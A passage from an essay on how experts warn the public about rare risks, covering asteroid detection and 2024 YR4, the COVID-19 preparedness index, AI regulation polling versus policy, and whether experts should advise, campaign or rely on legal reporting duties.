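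Sencer lost his job after acting against a pandemic that never arrived, and the men in L'Aquila faced prison after people understood them to be ruling out an earthquake. Experts who remember both cases may decide to say as little as possible. That protects them, but it leaves the public to rely on people who are willing to sound certain, such as the technician with the radon detector.

### Asteroids: a small programme that lasted

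Astronomers had proposed a systematic search for dangerous asteroids before the public took much interest. Congress asked NASA to study the question in 1990, and a 1992 NASA report recommended a network of telescopes. In July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. Millions of people saw the pictures, and members of Congress asked NASA for a plan. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached the goal slightly late.

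Two popular films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, also came out in 1998, too late to have inspired the search, but they probably made it easier to defend. The comet had shown people what an impact looks like without hurting anyone, which is about the best substitute for experience when a risk is rare. The search was also cheap and threatened no industry.

Smaller asteroids have been harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then, partly because Congress had not provided enough money for a suitable space telescope.

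Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system in early 2025. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid in December 2024, and they calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032. It was big enough to destroy a city but not to cause a global catastrophe. The international warning network had agreed to issue a notice whenever the chance of impact by an asteroid wider than 10 metres exceeded 1%, and it issued one in January. The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1% in February and fell almost to zero within a week.

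A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal in estimates of the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, though it can look like a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, and that the Earth lies inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations narrow the strip to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. When another observation narrows the strip again and leaves the Earth outside it, the chance drops to zero.

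Astronomers explained this while the number was still rising, and the episode caused no obvious loss of trust. They had two advantages over the officials of 1976. They could calculate a probability that everyone expected to change, and they had chosen the threshold before anyone knew which asteroid would cross it. Issuing a notice also costs almost nothing, whereas vaccinating a country is expensive and may injure people. The episode did not test whether governments would pay to deflect an asteroid.

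### COVID-19: the best-prepared country on paper

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by two American organisations and a British research company, ranked 195 countries by their preparation for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second. The average was about 40, and the index warned that no country was fully prepared. Within a few months the United States and Britain were both struggling with COVID-19, which eventually killed more than a million Americans.

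The ranking looked foolish, but simply comparing its scores with death counts is misleading. Rich countries tend to have high scores, many old people and good records of deaths. COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones, and many poor countries failed to record most of their deaths. A later analysis that corrected for age and unrecorded deaths found that countries with higher scores generally did better, though the United States remained a clear exception.

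An index of this kind can count laboratories and written plans more easily than measure whether leaders will use them or people will cooperate. A 2022 paper in *The Lancet* found that infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another, while the usual preparedness scores explained little of the difference. Trust may partly reflect other differences between countries, but the finding suggests why a well-equipped country could still fail to contain infections.

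Few voters demanded preparation for a pandemic before 2020. Afterwards, most people surveyed by Gilens and colleagues, including most Trump voters and most of those who distrusted the government, said the government should have spent more on preparation in advance, though this is easy to say in hindsight. When the survey was repeated in 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points, a modest decline compared with the loss of interest in New Orleans's levees.

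### AI: does policy follow opinion?

Many people want their governments to do more about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% wanted rules on safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Congress passed no general law on AI safety that year. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.

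Policy has sometimes matched public opinion. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and some states have since passed safety laws. But governors and state officials from both parties had also opposed the moratorium, so the vote doesn't show that senators were following the polls.

American AI policy would probably be stricter if it followed majority opinion. One reason it isn't may be that the polls ask about AI alone. People who tell a pollster they want AI regulation resemble the participants who called extinction the top priority when Coleman and colleagues asked about nothing else. Their answers may be sincere, but a politician needs to know what they would give up for regulation.

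Suppose that 70% of voters want stricter rules, but only 2% would change their vote to get them and 1% to stop them. A senator who opposes the rules then loses about one percentage point, which a popular position on taxes or a well-funded campaign could easily win back. Noll adds that businesses that would pay for a regulation oppose it nearly every time, while public pressure comes and goes. AI companies can follow a bill for months after most voters have forgotten it.

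Governments therefore seem to follow voters only on the few opinions that decide votes, and they also respond to groups that stay organised. On prevention and AI, experts may need to make a danger matter at election time rather than persuade the public that it is real. That work is much closer to campaigning than to assessment.

### Advise, campaign or write it into law

Experts who only summarise the evidence are the most likely to be believed by every party. But nobody has to act on their summaries, and other people may explain the findings badly, as the official in L'Aquila did. Sencer and Millar concluded that scientists should brief the press regularly themselves instead of leaving it to politicians. They thought Ford's prominence had made a health programme look like an election stunt. Experts can speak to the press and remain neutral if they give the probability and say what evidence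 would change it.

Public campaigning can draw attention to prevention, which usually gets little, as the scientists who publicised nuclear winter understood. But people who campaign against rare risks will look wrong most of the time. If an expert warns of five unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening in the next decade, there is a 77% chance that none of them will happen (0.95^5). All five warnings would then look like false alarms, even if they were correct.

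Campaigners may also stop looking for evidence against their own case. Neustadt and Fineberg listed "zeal by health professionals to make their lay superiors do right" among the failings of the swine flu programme. Anyone can also use fear to promote a false claim. Noll describes how nineteenth-century investors in direct-current electricity persuaded several American states that alternating current was more dangerous, which was false and delayed a better technology for years. Baum proposes that researchers help citizens to organise. This would give citizens more influence, but it would not by itself make their information more reliable.

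The remaining choice is to require officials by law to look for a danger and report on it, even when voters are thinking about something else. The law can also set in advance what will trigger action. This should protect trust, because nobody can accuse experts of raising an alarm to suit themselves if they publish on a set date or at an agreed threshold. But experts lose some freedom, since the law defines what they must look for, and a danger that legislators have not imagined may get no attention.

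A duty also needs money and someone to enforce it. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's levees and expected to finish in 1978. It later postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.
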